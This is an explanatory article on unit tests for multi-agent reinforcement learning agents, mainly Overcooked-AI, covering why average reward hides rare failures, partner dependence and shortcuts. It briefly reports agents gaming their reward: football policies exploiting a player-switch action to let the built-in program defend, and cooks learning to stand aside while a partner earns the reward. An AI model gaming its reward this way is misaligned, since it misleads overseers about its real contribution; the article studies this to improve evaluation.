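# Unit tests for multi-agent reinforcement learning agents: what they show that reward does not

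## What a unit test of a trained agent is

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several computer programs learn by trial and error to act in the same environment, such as a board game, a warehouse full of robots, or a simulated kitchen. A unit test puts one of these programs in a small designed situation. The tester chooses where everything starts, fixes how the other participants will behave, sets a time limit, and checks whether the program does one particular thing, such as stepping out of a corridor that a teammate needs. The name and the idea come from software engineering. Researchers more often judge trained programs by their average points or number of wins over many ordinary games. Unit tests interest researchers because these overall scores can hide serious failures.

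### Agents, policies and returns

An agent is a program that makes decisions. At each time step it receives an observation of the environment's state, chooses an action, and receives a number called the reward, which a designer has defined so that higher totals mean better work. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing actions. The textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer, 2024) defines a policy as a function that takes the current state, or what the agent has observed so far, and selects an action or gives each action a probability. In deep reinforcement learning, that function is a neural network.

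An episode is one complete run, from a starting state to an end such as checkmate or a limit on the number of steps. The return is the sum of the rewards the agent collects in that run. (Training algorithms usually give later rewards less weight. With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward that arrives t steps later is multiplied by 0.99^t.) Training adjusts the policy to raise the mean return over many episodes, commonly called the "average reward". Nobody shows the agent how to do the task, so training keeps whatever behaviour happened to raise the return and does little to shape behaviour in situations that seldom came up.

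A second agent complicates this because the state now changes according to the joint action, the combination of all agents' actions. In rock-paper-scissors, rock earns +1 against scissors and −1 against paper, so its value depends on how the other player plays. While the other player is also learning, that value changes, and so does each agent's best policy. Albrecht and colleagues call this non-stationarity and treat it as a central problem of the field.

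### Partners and opponents

In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward, and the other agent is a partner. In a competitive game, the agents' goals conflict, and the other agent is an opponent. Chess is the usual example, with +1 for the winner and −1 for the loser. Theorists call such games zero-sum because the rewards always add up to zero. Many situations lie in between and are called mixed-motive. Albrecht and colleagues use a foraging task in which robots collect items, some of which take two or more robots to pick up, and only the robots that helped with an item earn a reward for it. The robots compete for the easy items but must cooperate to collect the hard ones. Team games also combine cooperation and competition. *MARL-BattleGrounds* (Hawili, Altmann and Ramamoorthy, 2026) introduced a five-a-side combat game in which teammates share a result of +1, 0 or −1 and the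 other team gets the opposite. A team's expected reward therefore equals its win rate minus its loss rate.

The difference between a partner and an opponent matters most when the other agent makes a mistake. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two small game trees. In the competitive one, the agent plans for the worst and picks a branch that guarantees at least 3 points, then gets 7 because the opponent makes a mistake. In the cooperative one, the agent picks the branch that leads to 8 points if its partner plays perfectly, but the partner makes a mistake and both get 1. So an opponent's errors can only help an agent that has planned correctly for the worst case, while an agent that counts on a perfect partner can lose almost everything. Trained agents in competitive games fall short of that worst-case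 ideal. Theorists measure the shortfall as exploitability, which is how much more a best-responding opponent gains against a policy than it would if both sides played optimally.

### Self-play and Elo ratings

An agent needs somebody to train with, and the easiest partner to supply is a copy of itself. *A Survey on Self-play Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2024) characterises self-play by an agent's interactions with copies or past versions of itself. Self-play has produced strong play against human experts in Go, Dota 2 and StarCraft. A well-known flaw is that an agent that plays only its latest version can forget how to beat earlier ones. *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) addresses this by having the agent play 80% of its training games against its current version and 20% against past ones. The problem remains, and *Intercepting an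 Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) discusses a remedy in which training draws from a pool of past opponents and picks the harder ones more often.

Self-play can also go wrong between partners, because two copies that learn together can settle on private conventions. Carroll and colleagues describe agents for Hanabi, a cooperative card game, that learned to use the hint "red" or "yellow" to signal that the newest card was playable. This works perfectly between the copies, but a human partner would not know what the hint meant. Such agents lack what researchers call zero-shot coordination, the ability to work well with a partner they never trained with.

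For competitive games the standard yardstick is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. It is a number fitted to game results so that the gap between two players predicts how they will score against each other. If A has rating R_A and B has rating R_B, A's expected score (the chance of a win plus half the chance of a draw) is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)).

A player with a 100-point lead in rating is expected to score 64%, and one with a 200-point lead 76%. After each game the winner's rating rises and the loser's falls, and both change more if the result was a surprise. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a chess beginner starts around 800 and a professional is around 2400. Ratings are meaningful only within the pool of players whose games produced them.

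### The Overcooked-AI kitchen

The main example of unit testing for agents uses Overcooked-AI, a cooking game based on the commercial video game *Overcooked*. Carroll and colleagues built it in 2019 because they could not find an environment designed to make coordination hard.

Two cooks share a small grid with counters, pots, a serving area, and dispensers that never run out of onions or dishes. Each time step, each cook takes one of six actions: move up, down, left or right, do nothing, or "interact", whose effect depends on the tile in front of the cook. To make a soup, the cooks put three onions in a pot and let them cook for 20 time steps. One of them then puts the soup in a dish and carries it to the serving area. Each served soup earns both cooks 20 points, and nothing else earns points. Carroll and colleagues measured returns over games of 400 steps, so a return of 200 means ten soups.

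The kind of coordination the game requires depends on the kitchen layout. The cooks keep colliding in Cramped Room, while in Forced Coordination neither cook can serve a soup alone. The experiments in *NestRL* (2026) use a version with several recipes, where the partners also have to agree on which dish to make.

### From software test to agent test

Suppose a programmer writes a function that returns the number of days in a month. A unit test for it consists of a chosen input and the output the programmer expects. For example, February 2027 should give 28, and February 2028 should give 29. A careful programmer also tests February 2100, which has 28 days even though 2100 is divisible by four. A function that applies only the divide-by-four rule gets that month wrong, although it is right for every month from 1901 to 2099. Rare but possible inputs like this are called edge cases. Testing the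 function on random recent dates would never expose the error, so programmers write edge cases down in advance, each with its correct answer.

Knott, Carroll and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Collaborative Agents*, applied unit testing to agents in Overcooked-AI. In one test, the partner is already holding a plate, a pot still needs an onion, and the tested agent is in the best position to get one. The agent should fetch the onion and put it in the pot. A person looking at the kitchen can immediately see that this is the right action however the partner plays.

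The equivalent of a software test's input is a starting situation and a fixed rule for the partner's behaviour. The starting situation specifies where both cooks stand, what they hold, how full the pots are, and what lies on the counters. The rule is needed because the partner can change the kitchen after the first step. The partner might stand still, act at random, or keep trying to deliver the soup it holds. It may also react to the tested agent, as long as the rule behind its reactions stays the same. Knott and colleagues point out that the other agent is then in effect "part of the environment". This leaves a single-agent problem with a definite best solution, which doesn't shift as the partner learns.

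An agent test needs a time limit because a policy keeps acting for as long as the episode runs, whereas a function finishes when it returns a value. Without a limit, a cook that wandered at random would eventually pick up an onion, drop it in the pot and pass the test.

The expected output becomes a success criterion, here an onion in the pot before time runs out. Software engineers call whatever decides between pass and fail a test oracle. Here the oracle could be a few lines of code that inspect the pot, but for vaguer requirements it might have to be a person. The criterion is separate from the reward. An agent can pass the onion test without earning any points, because points come only when somebody serves a soup.

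### Where the analogy bends

An irrelevant change can alter what a learned policy does, whereas changing a comment or the screen colour in a calendar program does not alter the length of February. Knott and colleagues found that policies trained with deep reinforcement learning could fail when there were irrelevant dishes on the counters, which a human cook would simply ignore. Similarly, the tested agent might fetch the onion when it starts on one tile but dither when it starts one tile to the left.

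One run of a test therefore reveals little. Knott and colleagues wrote several versions of each situation, with the agent, its partner and the objects on the counters in slightly different positions, and ran 50 trials per test. The score is the proportion of trials the agent passes. Unlike the result of an ordinary software test, this pass rate is an estimate with a margin of error. If the 50 trials are independent and the true rate is one half, the standard error is about seven percentage points. A small difference between two agents on a single test is therefore very weak evidence that one is better at it.

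The "unit" in a test of a trained agent is also a situation, whereas in software it is a piece of code that a programmer can test alone. A neural network policy has no separable piece for fetching onions, so the test runs the whole agent in the chosen situation. A failure therefore shows where the agent goes wrong, but not which part of the network is responsible.

A unit test also needs a known right answer. The calendar supplies one for February 2100, but no rulebook for Overcooked-AI lists correct moves, so the tester has to find situations in which the correct move is beyond dispute. A small change can make a situation ambiguous. If the partner in the onion test held nothing instead of a plate, fetching a dish and fetching an onion would both be reasonable, and the better choice would depend on the partner's habits. Knott and colleagues discarded such situations, which they found relatively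 rare in Overcooked-AI. There is less reason to expect them to be rare in a competitive game, where the best move against one opponent may be a blunder against another.

### Earlier suites of small tasks

Researchers had built collections of small designed tasks before 2021, and two of them already used the phrase "unit test". In *StarCraft II* (2017), Vinyals, Ewalds and colleagues released seven mini-games alongside the full strategy game, each with a fixed time limit and its own scoring. In MoveToBeacon, which they describe as a unit test, a single soldier earns a point each time it reaches a marked spot. In BuildMarines, the agent has to build workers, supply depots, barracks and then soldiers. The scores showed where learning had stalled. The best trained networks averaged 26 on MoveToBeacon against 28 for a grandmaster, and 6 on BuildMarines against the grandmaster's 133. In the full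 game, their agents never beat the easiest built-in opponent, but that result alone does not show which skill was missing. A year later, the agent in *Relational Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) beat the grandmaster's score on four of the seven mini-games.

*Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning*, or bsuite (Osband, Doron and colleagues, 2019), uses even simpler tasks. Each experiment is meant to test one ability and to get harder smoothly. In the memory task, the agent sees a single bit at the first step and must report it at step N. One algorithm with a recurrent network, which carries information from step to step, did well up to N = 30. Beyond that it did no better than chance, because the training procedure passed error signals back through exactly 30 steps.

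Both suites, however, measure learning. Researchers train an agent on the task itself and measure how much reward it earns, in order to compare algorithms. The bsuite tasks also involve no other agents. Knott and colleagues instead took agents that had finished training on the ordinary game and placed them, without further training, in situations they might never have encountered, with a partner whose behaviour the tester had chosen.

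## Why average reward and win rate miss failures

An agent can earn a high average score while failing badly in particular situations. This happens for several reasons, and a remedy for one often doesn't help with another. For example, running more episodes will eventually expose a rare failure, but not a failure in a situation the evaluation never includes.

### Rare failures

The expected return is an average over the situations that can come up. If situation s comes up in a share p(s) of episodes, and the agent's mean return in those episodes is R(s), then

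expected return = Σ p(s) R(s).

A failure therefore lowers the average only in proportion to how often the situation that causes it occurs. Suppose a cook in Overcooked-AI normally earns 200 points per game, but in one game in 500 it gets stuck at the start and earns nothing. Its expected return is 0.998 × 200 = 199.6. The failure lowers the average by 0.2%, or a fiftieth of the reward for one soup. A slightly slower cook that never gets stuck and earns 199 points every game would rank below it.

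A typical evaluation of 100 independent games has about an 82% chance (0.998^100) of missing the failure entirely. If one of the games does include it, the mean falls by two points. That drop is easy to mistake for noise, since the standard error of the mean is also two points if ordinary games vary with a standard deviation of one soup. Yet a million games after deployment would contain about 2,000 of these failures. A tester needs about 1,500 games for a 95% chance of seeing at least one.

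If a stuck cook means only some unserved soup, the 0.2% loss of reward reflects the harm accurately and the average is a fair summary. The average misleads when a failure does far more harm than the lost reward reflects. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) imagine a car company for which one accident outweighs the benefit of 100 million miles of faultless driving. To be reasonably confident that a failure rate is below ε, a tester needs at least 1/ε trials, so the company would have to drive at least 100 million test miles.

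Uesato and colleagues trained a simulated humanoid to stand without falling. After 300,000 training episodes, it fell about once in 110,000 episodes. At that rate, testers would need about 330,000 random episodes, more than the whole of training, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. Uesato and colleagues then trained a predictor on the falls of earlier, weaker versions of the agent and started episodes from the poses the predictor rated riskiest. In the median case, they found a fall within 33 episodes.

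Rare failures happen more often as agents are used more. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) notes that if a billion people continuously run agents built on language models, a failure with a probability of one in a billion can still happen many times.

A high return doesn't guarantee safety, even when the reward covers the exact failure the designer is worried about. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) studied CartPole, a single-agent task in which a cart must keep a pole balanced and an episode fails if the pole falls or the cart leaves its track. Its verifier calculates bounds on every state a policy could reach from any permitted start. It could not prove any of the policies with near-maximal return safe for 200 steps, and it could prove one safe for only 27. The bounds deliberately overestimate the set of reachable states, so a "safe" verdict is a proof but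 an "unsafe" one may be a false alarm. The policies were also decision trees, not neural networks. A near-perfect average return was poor evidence that a policy would keep the pole up, though the result doesn't show that each policy would drop it.

### Changed conditions

The shares p(s) in the formula depend on the set-up, so they differ between training and real use. If a situation never occurs in training, its share there is zero, and failing in it would not lower the agent's average training reward. In a cooperative game the partner largely determines which situations occur, so a new partner is enough to change the shares.

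Carroll and colleagues measured the effect in five Overcooked-AI kitchens. They recorded about 16 games between pairs of people in each kitchen, split the recordings in two, and trained a behaviour cloning (BC) model on each half to copy the players' actions. One model served as a training partner, and the other stood in for a human at test time. Agents trained in self-play earned excellent returns with copies of themselves but far less with the human stand-in, and struggled to match even a plain BC model in the same role. Agents trained with the first BC model did much better with the stand-in.

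In the games in one kitchen, Asymmetric Advantages, the self-play agents went wrong because they used only the top one of the two pots, while humans use both. When the partner filled the bottom pot, the agent stood waiting for a soup from the top one. Self-play had never penalised this habit because the agent's training partner was a copy of itself, which also ignored the bottom pot.

Carroll and colleagues then recruited 60 people, each of whom played with one type of agent. The agent trained with a BC model earned more than the self-play agents in three kitchens and about the same as the better of them in the other two. The difference was smaller than in simulation, perhaps because people learn to work around an agent's habits. The researchers had also excluded 41 games. In many of these, the participant mainly got in the agent's way, apparently to find out where it would break. With those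 games included, the advantage over ordinary self-play was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06). Such games make averages harder to compare, but a tester would want to look at them first.

Why do self-play agents do so badly with strangers? They might have learned incompatible conventions, or they might simply be lost in states they have never seen. Gessler, Ellis and colleagues (2025), in *OvercookedV2*, separated the two explanations. They trained ten agents independently in each of the same five kitchens and paired them with one another. They then trained ten more in self-play, but started each episode from a state collected in games between different agents. No agent ever trained with a stranger, so no shared convention could form. The agents only saw more of the kitchen's possible states. The average returns were:

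| Kitchen | With its own copy | With a stranger | With a stranger, after training from varied states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 255 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 278 | 278 | 276 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 140 |

Most of the loss disappeared, so unfamiliar states caused most of it. Unit tests can target this cause because a tester can place an agent directly in an unfamiliar state.

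The top rows also need careful interpretation. Ten agents trained by the same method may be unfamiliar partners, but they are rather similar to one another, and a person can behave in more unusual ways. Gessler and colleagues played with the agents that Carroll and colleagues had put online and found that the agents failed even in Cramped Room, the simplest kitchen. When the human left plates on several counters, the agents stood in corners or kept picking up and putting down the same onion.

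Testing with more people is expensive. Knott and colleagues tried it before they wrote their unit tests, but people differed so much that the researchers could learn little from the scores without huge samples.

### A partner who does the work

Because partners share one reward, the return measures the team's performance, not each agent's contribution. When Carroll and colleagues filtered their recordings, they estimated that one person working alone could earn about 220 points in Cramped Room over roughly 1,200 steps. A pair that scores 220 in that time might therefore be two slow cooks, or one good cook and a partner who does nothing.

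Training can produce the bystander. Carroll and colleagues found that in most kitchens, agents trained from the start with a competent BC model never learned to play well and instead let the model collect the reward alone. This is likely because an agent that is still learning gets in the way when it tries to help, so it earns more at first by standing aside. The researchers fixed this by training each agent in self-play before gradually introducing the BC model. Forced Coordination did not need the fix because neither cook can earn anything alone in that kitchen. Even with the fix, the trained agent left most of the hard work to its partner in one of the two starting positions in Asymmetric Advantages.

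The partner can also be part of the game's own software. In the football simulator *Google Research Football* (Kurach, Raichuk and colleagues, 2019), the agent normally controls one player at a time and a built-in program moves its teammates. The designers at first included an action for switching to a different player in defence, but removed it because policies tended to exploit it to hand control back to the built-in program. If they had looked only at the goal difference, they would have credited the agent with the program's defending.

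A tester can rule out this kind of help by pairing the agent with a partner that does nothing. Some researchers directly measure how much teammates depend on one another.

### Shortcuts

A task may not require the skill its designers had in mind. The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC) was for years the most popular benchmark in cooperative multi-agent learning. It consists of 14 small battles in which each agent commands one unit, sees only what is near that unit, and fights alongside the others against the game's built-in AI. Researchers took a high win rate as a sign that agents could coordinate with partial information. By 2022 the best algorithms had win rates near 100% in most of the battles.

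In *SMACv2*, Ellis, Cook and colleagues (2022) suspected that the battles were too predictable. If a battle always starts the same way and the same orders always have the same effects, some fixed list of orders is as good as any policy. An agent could memorize that list and ignore the battlefield. To check, they trained "open-loop" policies, whose only inputs were the time step and the agent's ID number, and compared them with ordinary policies trained by the same two algorithms, MAPPO and QMIX.

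On four maps, the open-loop MAPPO policies won as often as the ordinary ones. On others, such as a battle of 27 marines against 30, their win rates were lower but still high. Where MAPPO's open-loop policies did poorly, the researchers tried QMIX, which succeeded on some of those maps. There were only four maps where neither algorithm found a good open-loop policy, including "corridor", in which six units have to hold a narrow passage against 24.

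SMAC blocks illegal orders, such as attacking an enemy that is out of range, and the open-loop policies kept this filter, so they still had some information about enemy positions. However, a separate experiment supported the same conclusion. Ellis and colleagues trained a second network to reproduce the estimates that trained QMIX agents make of how much reward the team can still expect, using only the time step. Its outputs were within 10% of the QMIX estimates on all but two of the maps they examined.

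On many SMAC maps, then, a high win rate could not show whether an agent was reacting to the battle or following a memorised list of orders. This does not prove that the ordinary agents had memorised theirs.

Later benchmarks made memorising harder. SMACv2 draws each team's units and starting positions at random and gives units their true sight and attack ranges. The open-loop policy failed on every map, including those where MAPPO and QMIX did well. A harder variant also hides each enemy from everyone except the first agent to spot it, so teammates have to communicate through their behaviour. OvercookedV2 limits how far each cook can see, shows the recipe only to a cook standing near it, and can randomise where the cooks start. In one of its simplest new kitchens, self-play agents averaged 154 points with their own partners and −55 with strangers, because wrong deliveries are penalised.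 Training from varied states raised the score with strangers only to −17, so unfamiliar states were not the main problem here. Hawili and colleagues released MARL-BattleGrounds, the five-a-side combat game, with 52 maps, ten of them reserved for validation and testing.

### Scores that depend on the opponent

In a competitive game, self-play produces no useful score at all. Let u(π, π′) be the expected reward of a player who uses policy π against an opponent who uses π′. In a zero-sum game the opponent's expected reward is −u(π, π′). If the game is also symmetric, so that both sides have the same options, the opponent's expected reward is u(π′, π) as well. Therefore

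u(π′, π) = −u(π, π′).

In self-play the two policies are the same, so π′ = π. This gives u(π, π) = −u(π, π), and therefore u(π, π) = 0.

In a symmetric game with a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, an agent that plays a copy of itself averages zero whether it is a beginner or a champion, because each copy wins as often as it loses. Chess is not quite symmetric, because White moves first, but the result holds if each copy plays both colours equally often. In cooperative games, the self-play return does at least track the copies' skill with each other, since two copies of a cook serve more soup as they improve. Researchers who trained agents to play hide-and-seek, a competitive game, dealt with the lack of a score that tracks skill partly by testing separate skills.

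The usual alternative is to measure the agent against an opponent, but then the score depends on the opponent. In their football simulator, Kurach and colleagues trained agent A against the built-in program at medium difficulty until A won by an average of 4.25 goals. They then froze A and trained agent B against it, and B beat A by an average of 11.93 goals. B was nevertheless only about level with the built-in program, losing to it by an average of 0.27 goals, with a standard deviation of 0.33 over five repetitions of the experiment.

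B had trained only against A, so any trick that worked on A's fixed habits raised B's reward, whether or not it would work on anyone else. Such play is non-transitive, meaning that beating a strong player does not imply beating the players that the strong player beats. The twelve-goal margin correctly measured how B performed against A, but it was a very poor measure of how well B played football in general.

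Later work on the simulator has trained agents against pools of opponents, as Zhang and colleagues describe in their survey. One later method, Fictitious Cross-Play, won over 94% of its games against an earlier system, TiKick, but this again measures play against one opponent. An Elo rating based on a large pool is better evidence, although an agent with a high rating can still have a weakness that no opponent in the pool can exploit.

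### What average scores do well

Average reward is still the natural place to start. Testers don't have to decide the right move in each situation, and anyone with the same environment and partners can repeat the measurement. It is also quick to measure. Kurach and colleagues ran their simulator at about 140 million steps a day on one six-core machine, which is enough for about 47,000 full matches. At that speed, a failure that happens in one match in 500 would occur more than 90 times a day. The average would still fall by only 0.2%, so a tester would have to look at the worst matches separately to find the failures.

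Good average performance also often goes with robustness. In Knott and colleagues' experiments, training with a varied group of BC models rather than one improved both the unit test scores and the average reward with held-out partners. The broadest evidence comes from *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), in which Li, Mao and colleagues ran 82,620 experiments on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drone swarms, traffic control and electricity networks. They trained agents under ideal conditions and then added 13 kinds of disturbance, such as noise in the agents' observations or random actions by one agent. Under mild disturbance, agents with higher ordinary reward also tended to cope better, but this link weakened steadily as the disturbances grew. Robustness to one kind of disturbance also did not reliably predict robustness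 to another.

Li and colleagues measured robustness as average reward under disturbance, so even their robustness scores could miss a rare failure. They also found that robustness could keep changing during training after ordinary reward had levelled off. Two saved versions of the same agent can therefore earn nearly the same ordinary reward but differ in how well they handle disturbances.

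## How a test suite is written: the Overcooked method

Testers have to think of a failure that average reward hides before they can test for it. Knott and colleagues wrote their Overcooked-AI tests by hand. They first listed situations that a good player should be able to handle, then turned each one into concrete cases where the right behaviour is obvious to a person. Finally, they watched trained agents and played with them to find situations missing from their list.

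### From a list of situations to a set of tests

What a cook in Overcooked-AI should do depends on the state of the kitchen and on the partner, so Knott and colleagues looked for edge cases in both. They considered kitchens with cooked soups that nobody had delivered, counters covered in objects, or an agent holding something useless. They also considered partners who are experts, who are beginners, who prefer delivering soups, or who have stopped playing for a while. They did not let a program search for the most damaging partner, because it could find one that blocks the serving area all game.

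In the second step, the researchers reduced each situation to one or two concrete cases, because a description like "too many objects on the counters" is too vague to score. In each case, a person with enough time to plan would have no doubt about what the agent should do. The researchers then wrote variants of each case by moving the cooks and objects.

*Into the Minds of the Chefs* (Ruhdorfer, 2023) later adapted the tests to two other kitchens, and its cases show how concrete a test has to be. In the crowded-counter test, the agent holds an onion, a pot needs an onion, more onions lie all over the counters, and the partner stands still. Another test has the same description without the extra onions. If an agent passes that test but fails the crowded one, the extra onions probably caused the failure.

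In the third step, Knott and colleagues trained several agents by different methods and watched them play. They also joined the games, steering them into unusual states and behaving in ways that people rarely do. When this suggested a new situation, they turned it into a test in the same way as the others. They point out that such a suite is never final, because testers can keep adding tests for failures they find or imagine.

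The third step makes the suite more useful for finding faults but makes the scores harder to interpret. If testers add a test because certain agents failed in that situation, those agents' low scores partly reflect how the testers chose the tests. Comparisons between training methods could therefore be unfair if the testers spent more time probing agents trained by one of them.

To avoid fitting their method to particular kitchens, the researchers developed it in kitchens from the 2019 study by Carroll and colleagues, then designed four new ones and wrote the final suite for those. In Bottleneck, the cooks often have to pass through a corridor that fits only one of them. Room is a large open space where play is fairly easy. In Center Objects, the quickest route for carrying things runs through the middle, which usually only one cook can use at a time. In Center Pots, the pots are easy to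 reach, but it is hard to get around them to everything else. The method therefore works beyond the kitchens it was developed in, although the rules of the game and the people writing the tests stayed the same.

### Three categories and ten tests

Knott and colleagues sorted the tests by what the success criterion depends on.

- In a state robustness test, the right response would be about the same with any partner. If a finished soup is sitting on a counter, the agent should deliver it whether its partner is an expert or a beginner.
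- In an agent robustness test, the right response depends on the partner, but the agent can work it out from the current scene. If both cooks hold onions, the pot needs only one and the partner is closer, the agent should put its own onion down.
- In an agent robustness with memory test, the agent has to know what the partner did earlier. A partner who has paused for one step looks exactly like one who has left the keyboard, and only the past steps can tell them apart.

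The full suite has ten types of test:

| Category | Situation | Response that passes |
|---|---|---|
| State | A soup is on a counter | Pick it up and deliver it |
| State | A dish or onion that the agent needs is on a counter | Pick it up |
| State | The agent is holding the wrong object | Put it down on a counter |
| State | The agent starts in an unlikely place | Adapt and carry on playing |
| State | An unlikely number of objects are on the counters | Play as normal |
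| Agent | The agent needs an object, but the partner is blocking the dispenser | Take the object from a counter |
| Agent | Both cooks hold the same object, and the partner is closer to using it | Put the object down on a counter |
| Agent | The agent is in the partner's path | Move out of the way |
| Agent with memory | The partner stands still | Take over the partner's tasks |
| Agent with memory | The partner acts at random | Take over the partner's tasks |

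Some tests make sense only in certain kitchens. Ruhdorfer had to leave the blocked-dispenser test out of both new kitchens. In Asymmetric Advantages, the cooks work in separate areas and never get in each other's way, and in Many Orders, another dispenser is always nearby. The adapted suite had 15 tests in 112 variants, so covering even two small kitchens by hand takes a good deal of work.

### One test in full

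The test in which the agent is in the partner's path makes a good example because every part of the specification affects the result. A version of it could look like this:

| Part of the test | Specification |
|---|---|
| Starting situation | The partner holds a finished soup, and the agent stands on the partner's shortest path to the serving area |
| Variants | Both cooks start on different tiles along the path; in some variants the partner carries an onion or a dish that a pot needs |
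| Partner's rule | Take the shortest path to the destination and never give way |
| Time limit | Ten steps |
| Pass condition | The agent leaves the path, and the partner gets past before time runs out |

The variants follow Ruhdorfer's list, which includes 12 of this kind for Many Orders. Knott and colleagues do not state their time limits, so the ten steps are only an illustration.

The partner has to be stubborn, because if it sometimes stepped back to let the agent through, the blockage could clear without the agent doing anything sensible. In many of the tests, Ruhdorfer used a planning program by Knott and colleagues as the partner, with their original settings. One version of this partner is entirely selfish. It always goes for the most urgent task, never pauses, and ignores the other cook when choosing a route. It also never moves aside after a collision, so an agent that waits for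 it to give way will wait until the test ends.

The time limit needs just as much care because an agent can get out of the way by accident. Suppose that exactly one of the six possible actions clears the path, and that one step aside is enough. An agent that picks actions at random passes within T steps with probability

1 − (5/6)^T.

This is 52% for a limit of four steps and 84% for ten. Ten steps would therefore be too generous here, unless the tester also required the agent to do something useful afterwards. But a limit of one or two steps could fail a good agent that finishes putting down an onion before it moves.

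Agents can pass some tests in the adapted suite by luck. Ruhdorfer ran an agent that acts at random, and it scored 0% in five of the six combinations of kitchen and category but 53% in the sixth, the agent robustness tests in Many Orders. The likely cause is the tests of moving aside, since Many Orders has 12 variants of them and Asymmetric Advantages has none. The agents that Ruhdorfer trained by ordinary self-play scored 57% on the same tests, only four percentage points more than the random agent. Knott and colleagues did not report a random baseline, so it is hard to tell how much of a middling score on their agent robustness tests is luck.

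### What a score of 50% means

If a test's true pass rate is p and its n trials are independent, the standard error of the score is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

Knott and colleagues ran 50 trials per test. With p = 0.5, the standard error of a score is then about seven percentage points, so a score of 50% is compatible with a true rate from about 36% to 64%. The difference between two such agents' scores has a standard error of ten points, so a tester would need a gap of about 20 points to be fairly sure that one agent is better on that test. Reducing the standard error of a single score to two points would take 625 trials.

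Averaging over a category reduces the standard error. In one kitchen, the five state robustness tests have 250 trials in total, which gives a standard error of about three points. The two memory tests have only 100 trials in total, so their standard error is five points.

The formula can also make a score look more precise than it is. If a test runs each of five variants ten times, an agent that always passes three variants and always fails the other two will score exactly 60% every time the tester repeats the experiment. But for estimating how the agent would do in other positions of the same kind, the sample is five variants rather than 50 trials, and the standard error is about 22 points. Only adding more variants would reduce that error.

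Training is another source of variation, because the same method can produce quite different agents from different random seeds. Knott and colleagues trained five agents for each method and reported the spread between them. On Ruhdorfer's agent robustness tests in Many Orders, agents from one method averaged 53%, with a spread of 24 points across five seeds. A researcher comparing training methods has to account for this variation, but a tester choosing between two finished agents can ignore it.

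### Checking the tests with a planner

A test can itself be wrong if the object is out of reach, the time limit is too short, or the response it counts as correct is a poor one. To check for such mistakes, Knott and colleagues ran the suite on an agent they expected to behave sensibly everywhere.

They called this agent a Theory of Mind (ToM) model, after the human ability to reason about what other people want and intend. It is a hand-built planner with no neural network. At each step, it lists the tasks that need doing, such as putting an onion in a pot or delivering a soup, chooses one, and picks an action that helps complete it. Its settings include how many tasks it looks ahead, how often it pauses, and whether it takes its partner into account. The researchers used it mainly as a stand-in for human players, but for this check they chose the settings that made it as capable as possible.

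They also tested the best BC model for each kitchen and the planner with settings fitted to recordings of human play. For both, they measured validation reward, the average reward with 20 held-out partners, half of them BC models and half ToM models.

| Agent | State | Agent | Agent with memory | Validation reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToM model, most capable settings | 86% | 95% | 75% | – |
| ToM model, fitted to human play | 81% | 74% | 53% | 77.7 |
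| BC model | 21% | 45% | 29% | 71.8 |

The top row is good evidence that most of the tests can be passed. It doesn't show whether the planner or the tests caused the remaining failures, such as the 14% in the state robustness tests.

The other two rows are more informative because the fitted planner and the BC model earned similar rewards, but their state robustness scores were 60 points apart. This gap is expected, since the BC model has little data to guide it in a state that the recorded games never reached, while the planner can plan from any state. The state tests therefore seem to detect the weakness they were written to detect, which barely shows in the reward.

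The planner scored 75% on the memory tests, higher than any of the trained agents, even though those had recurrent networks and therefore a memory. Knott and colleagues had expected it to do badly, because it has no memory apart from a rule that makes it act randomly when it has been stuck for a while. They took the result as a sign that the tests capture reasonable behaviour in general. The result also means that an agent can pass most of the memory tests without using memory. If the partner stands still, an agent that always does whatever most needs doing will take over the partner's work without having to detect that the partner has stopped.

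A test of memory needs a situation in which this simple approach fails. *Partner Modelling Emerges in Recurrent Agents (But Only When It Matters)* (2025), also set in Overcooked-AI, requires that the agent's best policy depend on hidden characteristics of its partner. One way to meet this requirement would be to write tests in pairs that start from an identical-looking scene, with a finished soup waiting next to the partner. In one test, the partner has been working steadily, so the agent should leave the soup to it and start on the next one. In the other, the partner has not moved for 20 steps, so the agent should deliver the soup itself. An agent without memory can't reliably pass both tests because it can't tell them apart.

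The planner is also not a very independent check on the tests, because the same team wrote both, and the planner's list of tasks closely resembles the list of responses that pass. If the team had a narrow idea of good play, the planner would probably reflect it and score well anyway. In Ruhdorfer's version, the partner in many of the tests is the planner itself with different settings. If that was also true of the original suite, the planner had the advantage of a partner that works the same way it does.

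Test scores from human players would also have been useful. If careful players often failed a test, the right response would be less obvious than the test's writers believed. Evidence that agents with high test scores have fewer serious failures with human partners would have been even more useful, but hard to get, because Knott and colleagues had found that results from games with people were so noisy.

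*Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (Wu, Pappu and colleagues, 2026) adds some of these checks. It tested 19 language models on 240 teamwork tasks, in most of which a scripted teammate causes a problem, for example by pressing the model to take an unsafe shortcut. Each model also does the task alone with all the facts, and in most cases again with a teammate who behaves well. Only tasks that the model can solve alone count towards its score. All the models passed most tasks when nothing went wrong, but their scores fell by 20 to 47 points in the versions with a problem. The controls make it hard to attribute this drop to a simple inability to do the tasks.

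The same idea would work in Overcooked-AI. If an agent fails to fetch an onion in a cluttered kitchen, the tester could clear the counters and run the test again. If the agent still fails, the problem is probably its general skill at the game rather than the clutter.

In Wu and colleagues' set-up, the scripted teammate's next line depends on how other language models classify what the tested model has just written. Wu and colleagues also checked these classifications against human judgement. Two people classified 40 of the messages between them without seeing the models' labels, and they chose the same label as the models 82.5% of the time. Knott and colleagues did not report how often people agree on what an Overcooked agent should do.

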